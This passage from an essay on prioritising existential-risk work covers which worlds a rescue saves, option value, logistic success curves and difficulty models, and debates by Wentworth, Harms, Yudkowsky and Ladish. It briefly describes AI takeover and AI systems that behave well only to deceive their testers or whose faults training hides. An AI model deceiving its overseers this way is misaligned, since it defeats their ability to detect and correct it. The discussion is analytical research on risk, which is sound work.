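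The result depends on where the project removes risk. If it removed one percentage point in each world, as asteroid defence might, it would be worth the full 0.001. In general, if ΔS is the increase in the chance of survival, the expected gain is

$$E[\Delta S \times F] = E[\Delta S]\,E[F] + \mathrm{Cov}(\Delta S, F)$$

The covariance, Cov, is negative here because the project tends to remove more risk in worse worlds. Its value, −0.00081, cancels about four-fifths of the first term.

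The correction is slightly larger if we take F strictly as the value of the future given survival. Well-run worlds survive more often, so the average F among worlds that survive without the project is about 12%.

The correction strengthens the case for working on the quality of the future. With S at 80% and F at 10%, an extra percentage point of quality was worth eight times as much as an extra point of survival. If the worlds that survival work saves have an F of only 1.9%, the point of quality is worth about 42 times as much. MacAskill and Trammell see no strong argument for a matching correction to S, since successfully improving the quality of the future doesn't suggest that survival was unlikely.

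A note in Forethought's 2026 version of the argument adds that, on some moral views, a rescued world could have negative expected value even if the average future is good, because the conditions that make catastrophe likely may also make threats and extreme suffering likely. In the example, if F in the badly run world were −2% instead of 1%, the average would still be positive, at 8.5%, but the expected F of a rescued world would be about −1%.

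The same note points out that a world that needs one rescue may soon need another. Suppose the risk of extinction is either 1% or 20% in every century, with equal credence. Survival is then worth an expected 100 centuries in the first case and five in the second, counting the present one, for an average of 52.5. But a catastrophe this century is 20 times as likely in the second case, so averting one that would otherwise have happened is worth only about 9.5 centuries.

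### A hidden fact that raises both danger and value

MacAskill and Trammell also give an example in which the need for a rescue is good news about the future. Nobody knows how much an AI system could achieve with a given amount of computation if its algorithms were as efficient as possible. If it could achieve a great deal, AI may reach dangerous abilities quickly, which makes a takeover more likely. But each unit of computation could also eventually produce more value. Averting a takeover would then be evidence that the future could be more valuable than we had thought.

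As an invented example, suppose high and low efficiency are equally likely. The risk of takeover and F are both 30% if efficiency is high and both 10% if it is low. The average F is 20%, but three-quarters of the takeovers that someone could avert are in the high-efficiency case. The expected F after averting one is therefore 25%, which makes a rescue worth a quarter more than it would be at the average F.

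MacAskill and Trammell think the argument about badly run worlds is stronger, because it is unclear how closely efficiency is connected with either danger or value, though they call this debatable. Both arguments can apply to the same project. For example, someone working on AI takeover has to consider what a near-takeover would suggest about governments and developers, and also about computing.

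### What a near-catastrophe is evidence of

A commenter on Trammell's essay objected that many catastrophes would be accidents, and an accidental nuclear war would not show that people are violent. Trammell replied that the Nuclear Threat Initiative still saves violent worlds disproportionately if any of its work prevents deliberate attacks. But he conceded that the difference between its work and deflecting asteroids may be small.

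Accidents weaken the argument but don't remove it. If we add ten percentage points of purely accidental risk to both of MacAskill and Trammell's worlds, the risks become 12% and 48%. A rescued world is then 80% likely to be badly run, and its expected F is 4.6% instead of 1.9%. Accidents may also be more common where governments are careless with their weapons. If so, they are still evidence that a world is badly run, though not that it is violent.

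Another commenter doubted that a near-catastrophe reveals much about lasting human nature. A leader about to start a nuclear war might be very unlike other people, or might have behaved differently in another situation. Even if most people would have done the same, later generations might learn to temper violent impulses through culture, social science or changes to human biology. The commenter compared the argument to letting a child keep a gun because, if something goes wrong, that will show the child was always going to be reckless.

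Trammell accepted this as a good reason not to rely on the nuclear example, but said that the link could depend on other things, such as how technology develops. The commenter answered that most of these also depend on human psychology, which can change. The efficiency of the best possible algorithms is an exception, because no reform could alter it. In that example, though, the need for a rescue makes the future look better.

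Institutions can change too. One reader pointed out that the psychologist Steven Pinker, whose work suggested the peaceful hypothesis, attributes the decline in violence mainly to trade, social norms and the growing power of women, and thinks our violent instincts have stayed much the same. If he is right, we need to know how long the conditions that caused the danger will last. If a badly-run world that survives has an even chance of becoming as good as the well-run one, its F rises from 1% to 10%. The average F is then 14.5%, and a rescued world's is about 10.5%, so the rescue keeps nearly three-quarters of its apparent value, up from a fifth.

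However, reform may have a deadline because, as Forethought argues, some decisions made this century could become permanent. If a society that has just escaped disaster makes these decisions before it improves, its faults could last. The argument from badly-run worlds is therefore more convincing the less time a society would have to reform between the catastrophe and these decisions.

Lukas Gloor raised a more practical difficulty in a 2022 comment. He often uses this kind of reasoning but is not sure that he ever gets useful conclusions from it. The reasoning matters only if we are very unsure what sort of world we live in, and people who are that unsure are usually badly placed to have much impact. If we already knew that the world was badly run, we would learn nothing new about it from the need for a rescue.

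Gloor's point limits how often the argument can change a decision, but we don't always need to know which world we are in. To rank asteroid defence against arms control, we may only need to judge which has a larger share of the catastrophes it prevents occurring in badly run worlds. The argument can also affect how a project is designed. If a defence against bioterrorism would prevent extinction, there must be people who are willing and able to kill everyone. One commenter suggested that in such a world it might be better to fund methods that would stop these people whatever technology they used.

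### Counting one's own choice as evidence

Trammell also asked whether people should treat their own decision to attempt a rescue as evidence about the future. Under evidential decision theory, they should count that evidence when choosing, because the theory ranks an act by how good they would expect the world to be if they learned they had done it. Causal decision theory leaves it out because it ranks an act by its effects.

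Causal and evidential decision theory both accept the calculation for the well-run and badly-run worlds, which concerns where a project would make a difference. They can disagree when making the decision is itself evidence of a good future. A commenter on *Which World Gets Saved* asked why our choice to restrain malicious people isn't evidence that others will restrain them in the future. Trammell replied that someone might expect a rescue to do more harm than good, yet also think that seeing themselves attempt it would be a sign of a good future. Evidential decision theory could then recommend the rescue when causal decision theory did not.

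Suppose we are equally likely to be in a cooperative world or a hostile one. The cooperative world has a 10% risk of extinction and a future worth 10. The hostile world has a 40% risk and a future worth −10. A project would remove all of the risk in either world. Under causal decision theory, its expected gain from the cooperative world is 0.5 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.5 and its expected loss from the hostile world is 0.5 × 0.4 × 10 = 2, so one should decline it.

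But suppose people take up such projects more often in cooperative worlds. Learning that one had taken up the project would raise the credence in a cooperative world to 70%, and learning that one had declined would lower it to 40%. The expected value of the future is then 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 if one acts and 0.4 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.6 × 0.6 × 10 = 0 if one declines. Evidential decision theory therefore favours the project, even though the project does more harm than good at even odds. The disagreement may disappear for people who already know how inclined they are to do such work, because they would learn little more about the world from their final decision.

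The theories can agree about projects that reduce risk by first making people better. For example, a campaign to widen people's moral concern can prevent a war only if people respond to it. Trammell notes that such a campaign disproportionately saves good worlds, because it lowers the risk only where it has also made people better. The covariance in the formula is then positive.

### Whether survivors can correct a bad future

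A common reply to these worries is that we should keep humanity alive and let later generations decide what to do, since they will know more than we do. They could choose not to settle space, or even to let humanity die out, whereas nobody can reverse extinction. This is the argument from option value, the value of keeping a choice open until one has better information.

*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* (2023) objects that people in the worst futures would probably have neither the power nor the desire to end them. A world whose people could reflect carefully and act together for everyone's good would be unlikely to be so terrible. The essay recommends putting some effort into preventing the worst outcomes, but does not recommend increasing the risk of extinction.

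*Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, an extract from Siebe Rozendal's 2019 philosophy thesis, gives two conditions for using the option. Later generations must be able to change course, and they must want to do so if the future looks bad. A civilisation that meets both conditions could probably avoid most bad futures in some less drastic way.

An example from Brauner and Grosse-Holz's *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* shows the size of the effect more clearly. Someone is unsure whether, after ideal reflection, they would care mainly about preventing suffering or would hold a balanced view that also values creating good lives. They are also unsure whether the agents who settle space will share their reflected values or be indifferent to them. The entries give the value of settling space.

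| | Indifferent agents | Good agents |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing suffering matters most | −100 | −10 |
| Balanced view | −5 | 100 |

If all four cases are equally likely, the average is −3.75. Good agents who cared mainly about suffering would choose not to settle space, which changes the −10 to zero and raises the average to −1.25, so the option not to settle is worth 2.5. The average would be 25 if indifferent agents also stopped whenever settlement was bad, but they have no reason to, so nearly all the possible benefit of the option lies in futures where nobody would use it.

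The value of the option also depends on who holds it. A commenter on the 2023 essay argued that even thoughtful people might accept enormous suffering for other benefits, or endorse harsh retribution. Deferring to later generations appeals more to someone who is unsure of their own values and expects them to reason well than to someone confident in unusual values.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz nevertheless conclude that reducing the risk of extinction is probably good on most of the views they consider, partly because the work can also improve the world that survives. Work to prevent nuclear war or a pandemic also prevents smaller disasters, which humanity would survive but which might leave it with worse values and more dangerous rivalries. They roughly estimate that preventing these smaller disasters has about half the long-term benefit of preventing extinction. Many such projects also require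 countries to cooperate.

This matters for Trammell's nuclear example, because an arms-control treaty might mostly save violent worlds and also make them less violent. In the badly run world, the project that cut the risk by a twentieth was worth 0.00019. It would be worth twice as much if it also improved that world enough to raise F by only 0.06 percentage points.

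## Wagers that a hard problem can be solved

The value of trying to prevent a catastrophe depends on how good the rescued world would be and how likely the attempt is to make the difference. Extra work on a problem achieves little if other people will solve it anyway or if nobody can. Many people therefore plan as if their problem is hard but solvable, even when they think it is probably easy or probably hopeless. In this section, a future is favourable, by the values of those who want a solution, if people can solve the problem.

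### The logistic success curve

If p is the chance of success, the odds of success are the ratio p/(1 − p). A 20% chance means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. The log odds, L, are the natural logarithm of this ratio, so they are zero at a 50% chance, negative below it and positive above it. Turning the definition around gives the chance of success for any value of L:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-L}}$$

The logistic success curve is S-shaped, steepest at 50% and nearly flat at both ends. Its slope is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. A small increase in the log odds therefore raises the chance of success by about p(1 − p) times the size of the increase, which explains the formula in Forethought's model of flourishing. At 50%, p(1 − p) is 0.25. At 1% it is 0.0099, so the same increase in the log odds raises the chance of success by about a twenty-fifth as much.

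Adding a fixed amount to the log odds multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, uses this in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a 2017 dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In the dialogue, Amber has invested in a company that makes drones to buy and sell goods in countries with poor markets. Its head sees no need to worry about people tricking the drones into handing over money. Amber hopes that advice from Coral, a security expert, could raise the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10%. Coral thinks that very tactful advice might multiply the odds of success by five, from 1,000,000 to 1 against to 200,000 to 1 against. Reaching 10% would take more than seven such improvements.

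The same fivefold push has very different effects elsewhere on the curve:

| Chance before | Chance after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.0005% | 0.0004 |
| 1% | 4.8% | 3.8 |
| 15% | 46.9% | 31.9 |
| 50% | 83.3% | 33.3 |
| 95% | 99.0% | 4.0 |

Coral gives 15% as an example of a chance worth trying to improve. But a push this large raises the chance most when it starts at about 31% and crosses the middle of the curve to reach 69%.

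Coral says only that success often follows such a curve. One way to get the curve is to assume that a project succeeds if the work done exceeds the problem's difficulty, and that our uncertainty about the difficulty is bell-shaped. Additional work is then most likely to turn failure into success when the work already done is near the middle of the range of possible difficulties. A different kind of uncertainty gives a different curve, and may change the point at which additional work helps most.

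### Planning for one case or for all of them

Suppose someone isn't sure whether a problem is easy, middling or hard, and a year of their work would add the same small amount to the log odds of solving it in each case. The expected effect of the work from each case is then proportional to their credence in that case multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the problem will be solved in that case.

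| Case | Credence | Chance of success | Credence × p(1 − p) | Share of impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30% | 95% | 0.01425 | 21% |
| Middle | 20% | 50% | 0.05000 | 72% |
| Hard | 50% | 1% | 0.00495 | 7% |

If the year of work adds 0.1 to the log odds, the overall chance of success rises by about 0.69 percentage points. The middle case contributes 0.5 of those points, or nearly three-quarters, even though it is the least likely case.

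The overall chance of success is 39%, which looks close to the steep part of the curve. Someone who put 39% into the formula would expect the year to add about 2.4 points, more than three times the correct figure. The estimate is too high because a credence near the middle may come from averaging cases in which the outcome is almost settled, as Forethought illustrated with the council vote.

This person could condition on the middle case, which means planning only for it, or weight all the cases, which means counting each by its probability times one's effect in it. The two methods can lead to different choices. Suppose Project A adds 0.1 to the log odds of success in the middle case and nothing in the others, while Project B adds 0.08 in all three. Someone who conditions on the middle case will choose A, because 0.1 is more than 0.08. But A raises the overall chance of success by only 0.50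 percentage points, while B raises it by 0.55. B is better as long as it adds at least 73% as much to the log odds in each case as A adds in the middle case.

Weighting also preserves differences in probability that conditioning discards. A push has the same effect in a case with a 10% chance of success as in one with a 90% chance, because p(1 − p) is 0.09 in both. But if one case is three times as likely as the other, a push there is worth three times as much.

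The sorting into cases may also be wrong. If the chance of success in the hard case were 10% instead of 1%, that case's share of the impact would rise from 7% to 41%, almost as much as the middle case. Someone who had stopped thinking about the hard case would be unlikely to notice such an error, so it is worth spending some time on cases that look hopeless, if only to check that they are.

Conditioning is most misleading when the work competes with other goals. In the middle case, the year of work gains 2.5 percentage points, but over all the cases it gains only 0.69. If the same year could do something else worth one percentage point, the person should do that instead, but someone who looked only at the middle case would choose the work.

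*You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* describes a similar mistake at the easy end of the curve. An AI safety researcher was fairly sure that people would solve alignment by default, but others kept telling him to continue working because of the remaining 1% chance of failure. The essay grants that 1% of something huge is still huge, but argues that a top priority should be reconsidered when it becomes perhaps 100 times less important. On the logistic curve, the drop in importance is smaller but still large, since the same effort adds a twenty-fifth as much to the chance of success at 99% as it does at 50%.

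The error grows if people condition repeatedly. Amber suggests assuming that Coral is wrong, because otherwise Amber can't win, and admits that she does this whenever victory starts to look unlikely. Coral could just about imagine doing it once in a lifetime. Five independent assumptions that each have a 30% chance of being true will all hold only 0.24% of the time. To match a plan that works regardless, a plan that needs all five must do more than 400 times as much good when they hold. Weighting outcomes by their probability keeps those odds in view and makes it harder to slip from betting on the assumptions into believing them.

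### Whether to aim for even odds

Since the curve is steepest at 50%, some AI safety researchers conclude that people should work on scenarios where success and failure are about equally likely. By this reasoning, someone who expects a 90% chance of success should look for ways the problem might be harder than it seems and prepare for those, while someone who expects a 10% chance should look for ways it might be easier. Many prominent alignment researchers think catastrophe is less likely than not, which helps explain why they spend so much time on scenarios that are worse than they expect.

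People also plan for bad scenarios for reasons unrelated to the curve. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, because a method that keeps secrets under that assumption also works when nobody is listening. People defending a system against an intelligent attacker have to expect the attacker to find its worst flaw. The optimist's reason does depend on the curve, and it stops applying sooner, when a scenario is so bad that nobody could succeed in it. Such a scenario lies past the steep part of the curve, on the flat part at the other end.

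The best target may still not be at 50%, because the formula assumes that the same effort shifts the log odds equally in every case. If one more person adds α to the log odds in a given case, their expected effect there is the credence in the case multiplied by αp(1 − p). Since p(1 − p) is 0.25 at 50% and 0.09 at 90%, the 90% case is the better target if the two cases are equally likely and α is more than 2.8 times as large in the 90% case.

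Neglect could easily make that much difference. If 100 people already work on the 50% case and 30 on the 90% case, and each newcomer's push is inversely proportional to the number already there, the newcomer's effect is proportional to 0.25/100 = 0.0025 in the first case and 0.09/30 = 0.003 in the second. The problem may also be more tractable in the easier case, with each month of research producing more. By contrast, if everything goes as badly as possible, a problem is often impossible to solve, and α is then close to zero.

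Some results, such as a good idea, a trained researcher or a well-run organisation, may be useful whether the problem turns out to be easy or hard. They are like Project B, which came out ahead despite its weaker effect because it worked in every case. Someone who mostly produces such results doesn't need to decide which case to bet on, and can choose problems that look tractable and that few others are working on.

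Failure may also be worse in some cases than in others. For example, if it is easy to make AI systems do what their users want, it will be easy for malicious users too. The chance of solving alignment would then be high, but preventing misuse might be much more urgent than if nobody could control the systems.

These replies do not undermine the curve at its extremes. A threefold difference in neglect can outweigh the difference between probabilities of 50% and 90%. But at odds of a million to one against, p(1 − p) is 250,000 times smaller than at even odds, and few differences in neglect are that large.

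### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

Using the logistic curve requires some idea of the chance of success. For many research problems, people can't even say whether a solution would take ten years of work or ten thousand. Cotton-Barratt (2014) presented simple models for such problems in the Oxford lecture *Prioritising under uncertainty*, and soon afterwards wrote an essay that gives practical fusion power and the Goldbach conjecture in mathematics as examples.

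The model assumes that a problem has a fixed difficulty D. People solve it completely once they have spent D units of resources on it, and achieve nothing before that. They don't know D, and their uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. As a rough test of this, Cotton-Barratt suggests that they should give no tenfold range of D more than a 30% credence.

The simplest way to represent this is to spread the credence evenly over orders of magnitude between a lower limit x and an upper limit y. A difficulty between 10 and 100 is then as likely as one between 100 and 1,000. The chance of solving the problem by the time people have spent z is

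$$P(D \le z) = \frac{\ln(z/x)}{\ln(y/x)}$$

and the chance that the next single unit will solve it, as judged before any work begins, is about

$$\frac{1}{z\,\ln(y/x)}$$

Suppose the limits are 1 and 10,000 researcher-years. Each doubling of the total then adds about 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success, whether the total goes from 10 to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000. But doubling from 1,000 takes 100 times as much work as doubling from 10, so a year of work adds 100 times as much to the chance of success when the total is 10 as when it is 1,000.

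This changes the advice to aim for even odds. The chance of success is 25% with 10 total years of work and 75% with 1,000. Both are equally far from 50%, so p(1 − p) is the same. The hundredfold difference in the value of an extra year comes entirely from how much work other people will do. When uncertainty about difficulty is this wide, it seems more useful to ask how neglected a problem is than how close its chance of success is to 50%.

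The model also avoids an error that comes from relying on a single best guess. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* applies similar assumptions to someone deciding whether to join a worldwide effort to solve a problem. If the rest of the world will put in 300 years of work and the best guess is that the problem requires 500, one more year appears worthless. If the problem could require anywhere from 1 to 10,000 years, one more year has about a 0.036% chance of being decisive, which may be more than enough to justify the work when the problem is globally important.

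People who have worked on a problem for a long time without success should update their estimates. Their failure removes the easy possibilities, and the chance that the next unit will succeed becomes

$$\frac{1}{z\,\ln(y/z)}$$

After 1,000 years of failure in the example, the next doubling has a 30% chance of success, up from the 7.5% that people would have given it at the start. That sounds too encouraging, and it depends heavily on the assumption that 10,000 years will certainly be enough. With an upper limit of a million, the chance is 10%. Cotton-Barratt also considers a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit and in which the chance that the next unit succeeds is a constant divided by z. The next doubling then has the same chance of success however long people have failed. Neither distribution allows for the possibility that the problem can't be solved. Someone who thinks that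 is 50% likely should halve all the chances they worked out before starting, and lower them further as the failures continue.

The even spread is an approximation, and Cotton-Barratt notes cases where it is inaccurate. If a project needs 1,000 units of routine work as well as a discovery of unknown difficulty, the first 999 units cannot finish it. If a slow but reliable method would take 100,000 units, much of the credence should go to that figure.

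Alignment may be a problem of this kind. *How hard a problem is alignment?* (2026) compares it with earlier efforts, using a scale drawn up by Chris Olah of Anthropic that runs from trivial through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and the P versus NP problem to impossible. The essay estimates that making steam engines safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years, and that rocketry up to the end of Apollo took about 3.5 million. People have spent between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years on AI safety so far, with a central estimate of 10,000. If we spread our credence about the total work needed evenly over orders of magnitude between 10,000 and 3.5 million person-years, doubling the work done so far would have about a 12% chance of solving the problem.

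I would not put much weight on that 12%, because a person-year is an unreliable unit when AI systems do a growing share of the research.

Alignment may also need a new idea more than it needs more people. The same is true of P versus NP, which is why it ranks as harder than Apollo on Olah's scale even though mathematicians have spent far fewer person-years on it.

Many fields contain many separate problems, and Cotton-Barratt argues that returns in such a field should also be roughly logarithmic. If there are about as many problems at each order of magnitude of difficulty, and harder problems are no more valuable on average, then each tenfold increase in spending solves a similar number of problems and brings a similar benefit. In one of his simulations, a field has 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last, and people work on all of them at once. An extra unit of work after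 1,000 units brings about a quarter of the benefit it brought after 200, compared with a fifth under exactly logarithmic returns. Work in such a field is less of a gamble, because people who never solve the hardest problems still benefit from solving the others.

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) used the model to compare preparing for human-level AI arriving within 20 years with preparing for it arriving in the 50 years after that. If AI comes early, people will have done less safety work by then, so each extra unit of work counts for more. He collected estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their median answers were that the early scenario was 0.22 times as likely as the later one, that present work was 1.5 times as relevant to the early scenario as to the later one, and that the later scenario would receive 10 times as much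 work in total. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so work on the early scenario was estimated to be about three times as valuable, even though that scenario was much less likely.

The forecasts are more than a decade old, and the result was uncertain from the start. Estimates of the ratio of total work ranged from 1.4 to 30, and at 1.4 the early scenario comes out worse, with a value of about 0.46. In a second model, in which work done now attracts more work later, the later scenario came out ahead by about 1.5 to 1.

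### Where trial and error fails

In most technical fields, people build something, see what goes wrong and try again. Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, argues that if this method works for AI alignment, humanity will probably survive anyway. He concludes that people who want to improve the odds should mostly ignore the easy case of the three and work on the worlds in which the method fails.

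Wentworth gives several reasons why trial and error might fail. AI systems might become more capable so suddenly that the first attempt has to succeed, or a system might behave well only to deceive the people testing it. People can also hide problems without meaning to. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop reporting errors, and the software fails silently. He thinks that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains an AI system to produce answers that people rate highly, has the same effect because it fixes some faults and makes the remaining ones harder to see.

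In other cases, nobody knows what to look for. Someone might ask an AI system for a cheap fusion generator, find that it works, and publish the design without asking whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but a laboratory test would have taken decades to reveal the harm. Wentworth adds that trial and error improves whatever people can measure, which may not be what they want. For example, a campaigner can learn by experiment how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not how to help Bob work out whether he should.

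Critics object to treating trial and error as either working or failing, because it may work well, badly or just well enough, and research could improve it. They also point out that most technical progress has come from trial and error, so other methods may achieve very little in the worlds where it fails. If we can do nothing useful in those worlds, they are a poor target for our efforts, however dangerous they are.

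A defender of Wentworth's argument can answer that companies already do a great deal of trial and error, because customers complain about faults and engineers fix them. Extra research of the same kind matters only if the companies' efforts would fall just short. Cotton-Barratt's model gives a rough estimate of how likely that is. Suppose companies will do 100 units of trial and error, safety researchers could add 10, and the amount needed is spread evenly over orders of magnitude from 1 to 10,000. There is a 50% chance that the companies' work is enough, a 1% chance that the extra 10 units make the difference, and a 49% chance that 110 units are too few. A different approach that cost the same would be better if it raised the chance of success by more than about 2.1 percentage points in the cases where 110 units are too few.

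The answer is weaker against research that makes each trial more informative. If better tools for inspecting AI systems, or experiments on systems with deliberately planted faults, doubled the value of all 100 units, the chance of success would rise by 7.5 points. Such work lets trial and error succeed in some worlds where it would otherwise have failed. An argument that sorts worlds into two fixed groups leaves out this effect.

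Harms (2025), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, considers whether people could start with a fairly capable AI system that mostly accepts correction and improve it step by step until it does so reliably. He agrees with Wentworth that this would probably fail, but disagrees that we can know this. He puts the chance of disaster from a sudden jump in abilities at 25%, from deception and hidden problems at 50%, and from confusion about what the goal is at 70%. If these are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%.

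The difference between "unlikely" and "hopeless" matters a great deal here because, on the logistic curve, a small push raises the chance of success about ten times as much at 11% as at 1%. By Harms's figures, cutting the danger from confusion by ten percentage points would raise the overall chance of success by 3.75 points, while the same cut in the danger from a sudden jump would raise it by only 1.5. When several things have to go right, a given improvement helps most if it is made to the one most likely to go wrong.

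In a comment on Harms's essay, Wentworth replied that training can reward a system for sounding as though it has searched its own mind for faults, but can't directly reward it for doing so. He also doubts that testing for something easier to observe would make the plan work, because people often misunderstand what they are measuring. If he is right, the three dangers are larger than Harms estimates and harder to reduce. If each were 80% likely, the chance of success would be 0.8%, and cutting any one of them by ten points would add only 0.4 points.

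## Acting on an assumption without believing it

People who face an almost hopeless problem sometimes pick an assumption that would make it solvable. They argue that if the assumption is false they will fail anyway, so they may as well assume it is true. This is a wager on a favourable future, meaning one where they can still succeed by their own standards. The argument can give them a good reason to act on the assumption, but no reason to believe it.

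### What the argument leaves out

Suppose the crew of a lifeboat has water for three days. The nearest land is to the east, too far to reach by rowing unless the current is flowing that way. The crew thinks there is a 10% chance that it is. With the current's help, rowing would give them a 50% chance of reaching land. One sailor says that without the current they will all die anyway, so they should assume it is flowing east and start rowing.

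The sailor has a point. If the crew will die whether they row or wait when the current is against them, that case doesn't affect the choice, just as the stalemate didn't affect the foundation's. Rowing then has a 5% chance of saving them, and waiting has none. Rowing would still be better even if the current had only one chance in a thousand of flowing east.

However, the sailor assumes that the crew will certainly die otherwise. A ship might find them if they stay near the wreck, but not if they row away. Rowing is better only if the ship's chance of finding them is below 5%. Someone who says "we will die anyway" may have rounded a 6% chance of rescue down to zero, which is enough to reverse the choice because rowing is also unlikely to succeed.

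The sailor has also assumed that rowing does no harm if the current is flowing the wrong way. Suppose a second lifeboat carries the same number of people, whose chance of rescue is 20% with the only radio and 10% without it. If the rowers take the radio with them, their own chance of rescue rises by five percentage points, but the other crew's falls by ten. Even a crew that is certain to die can make things worse for itself by rowing, because it will run out of water sooner.

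Finally, another plan might be better. If there is a 30% chance of a west wind, and a sail would then give the crew a 40% chance of reaching land, raising a sail has a 12% chance of success. The sailor's argument would support the sail just as well, because someone could say that without the wind they will all die anyway. To choose between the sail and the oars, the crew has to compare the sail's 12% with the oars' 5%.

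A sailor who had come to believe in the current would get this comparison wrong, because they would think rowing had a 50% chance of success.

### Yudkowsky's objections

In Yudkowsky's 2017 dialogue for MIRI, Amber, the drone investor, makes this argument. Coral replies that emotional pressure tempts people to slip into a private world where things are easier. She thinks people are most likely to make good plans if they face how bad the situation is.

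Yudkowsky returned to the subject in April 2022. He now thought humanity would almost certainly fail to solve AI alignment, and he suggested that people try to help humanity "die with dignity". He measured dignity by the log odds of survival, so a project that doubled a tiny chance of survival would earn one unit of dignity even if the chance still rounded to zero. An imaginary questioner asks whether to act as if a clever scheme will work, since everyone is dead if it doesn't. Yudkowsky answers no, mainly for three reasons.

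One is Coral's old worry that such assumptions accumulate. If they are independent, the chance that all of them are true falls quickly:

| Number of assumptions | Each 30% likely | Each 70% likely | Each 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 70% | 90% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 34% | 73% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 17% | 59% |
| 8 | 0.007% | 5.8% | 43% |

Suppose the lifeboat's crew can reach land by rowing only if five independent assumptions are true. Each is 30% likely, and if all five are true, the crew has a 50% chance of reaching land. Rowing then has a 0.12% chance of success, so waiting is better if a ship has a 1 in 800 chance of finding them. Each added assumption makes it harder to dismiss the alternatives as hopeless.

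Several assumptions are much more likely to all be true if they tend to be true together. If the first of five assumptions is 30% likely, and each of the other four is 80% likely once the earlier ones are true, there is a 12% chance that all five are true. That is about fifty times the chance if they were independent and each 30% likely. So it is worth checking whether a single fact would make several of them true.

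Like Coral, Yudkowsky would allow a person at most one bet of this kind. The limit makes more sense as a guard against a bad habit than as a mathematical rule, because he thinks people who argue this way usually don't keep count of their unlikely assumptions. Mathematically, a plan that needs five such assumptions is still the right choice if every alternative is worse.

Another reason is that any success will probably not come from the particular miracle someone has assumed. Yudkowsky expects that in any world that survives, the survivors will be people who kept working to improve their real, poor odds and were ready when something unexpectedly made the problem easier. Suppose twenty different developments could each make a problem solvable, each has a 0.5% chance of happening, and at most one of them will. A group that prepares perfectly for one of them has a 0.5% chance of success. A group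 with more general skills might have a 20% chance of using whichever development occurs. Since there is a 10% chance that one of the twenty occurs, this group's overall chance of success is 10% × 20%, or 2%.

In this example, the general approach is better as long as it gives at least a 5% chance of using a development that occurs. The chance may be lower if the developments require very different preparations. Yudkowsky's objection therefore depends on how much of the preparation is useful in more than one case. For example, a crew that keeps its flares dry could use them whether it meets a ship by the wreck or near the coast.

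His remaining reason is that desperate plans tend to cause harm. The people who propose them may dismiss every objection by saying that everyone is doomed anyway, and the plans take money and people away from more careful work. He also thinks plans in this field work much less well than they seem to on paper. A scheme that looked certain to him might have only an even chance of working, and one that looked 40% likely to work would have no chance. Zero is too extreme to take literally, but the crew should ask whether its estimate of a 50% chance of reaching land with a helpful current is also too high.

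Other people reject the claim that failure is nearly certain. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that this view seems wrong and would be very damaging if the people working on AI risk widely adopted it. If humanity has a reasonable chance of surviving without a desperate plan, the plan can't be justified by saying that humanity will fail anyway, and trying it puts much more at risk.

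### Playing to your outs

Jeffrey Ladish replied to Yudkowsky in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* with a comparison from the card game Magic: The Gathering. An "out" is a card that would still let a losing player win. Ladish explains that a player who is far behind should stop trying to limit the damage and plan for drawing an out, even if that draw is unlikely.

Suppose a player has 40 cards left to draw from. A cautious move delays defeat but can't prevent it. A risky move wins if the next card is one of two particular cards, and otherwise loses at once. The risky move has a 5% chance of winning, so a good player makes it.

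The argument works in the game because everything the sailor took for granted is true there. The player knows that the cautious move cannot win. Losing badly is no worse than losing narrowly, and nobody outside the game gets hurt. The player also knows which cards are in the deck and can check whether another move would win more often. Someone trying to prevent a real catastrophe would have to give reasons to believe each of these things.

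Ladish accepts most of this. He thinks he and Yudkowsky recommend the same strategy, doing whatever most improves the odds of survival while staying realistic about those odds. Neither recommends betting on one unlikely scheme, and Ladish says that playing to one's outs doesn't justify bad plans. He says people who have no outs should look for some, for example by finding talented researchers or policies that would allow more time.

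Yudkowsky and Ladish disagree about motivation. Yudkowsky wanted a goal people could reach even if humanity was doomed, so that they wouldn't have to deceive themselves to keep working. Ladish finds the language of dying depressing and prefers the image of a player who concentrates until the game is over. In the comments, Ladish was very confident that Yudkowsky's phrase was counterproductive for himself, but much less sure that his own would suit most people.

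Ladish also distinguishes between comfortable improbabilities and things that have to go right for humanity to avoid extinction. Suppose survival requires a technical method, enough time to apply it and a company willing to use it, and each has an independent 20% chance. The chance of having all three is 0.8%. A researcher who raises the chance of finding the method to 30% raises the total to 1.2%. The researcher can design the method for a world with enough time and a willing company, because it would be useless in any other. But the work adds only 0.4 percentage points to the chance of survival, and the researcher should use that figure when comparing it with other work.

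Several commenters on Ladish's essay doubted that the card game was a good model. A Magic player can list the cards that would win the game, but people working on AI risk cannot know all of their outs, and something they take for an out may not be one. A person who overlooks other people's chances of success may ruin those chances without noticing. One commenter added that if an out is just the next few turns going better than expected, ordinary sound play is usually better than a gamble. Ladish replied that finding outs is hard whatever slogan people use. He knew of none himself and was working on things that an out might require.

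Another worry was that a slogan about long shots would encourage dangerous schemes, since it is much easier to do great damage than to solve the problem. If 99 people respond by doing one unit of good each and one person does 200 units of harm, the slogan has done more harm than good. Ladish thought this concern was legitimate but said that people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to carry them out badly. His example was Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The example is only partly reassuring, because the attack still killed people.

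### Plans that need every condition and plans that need any one

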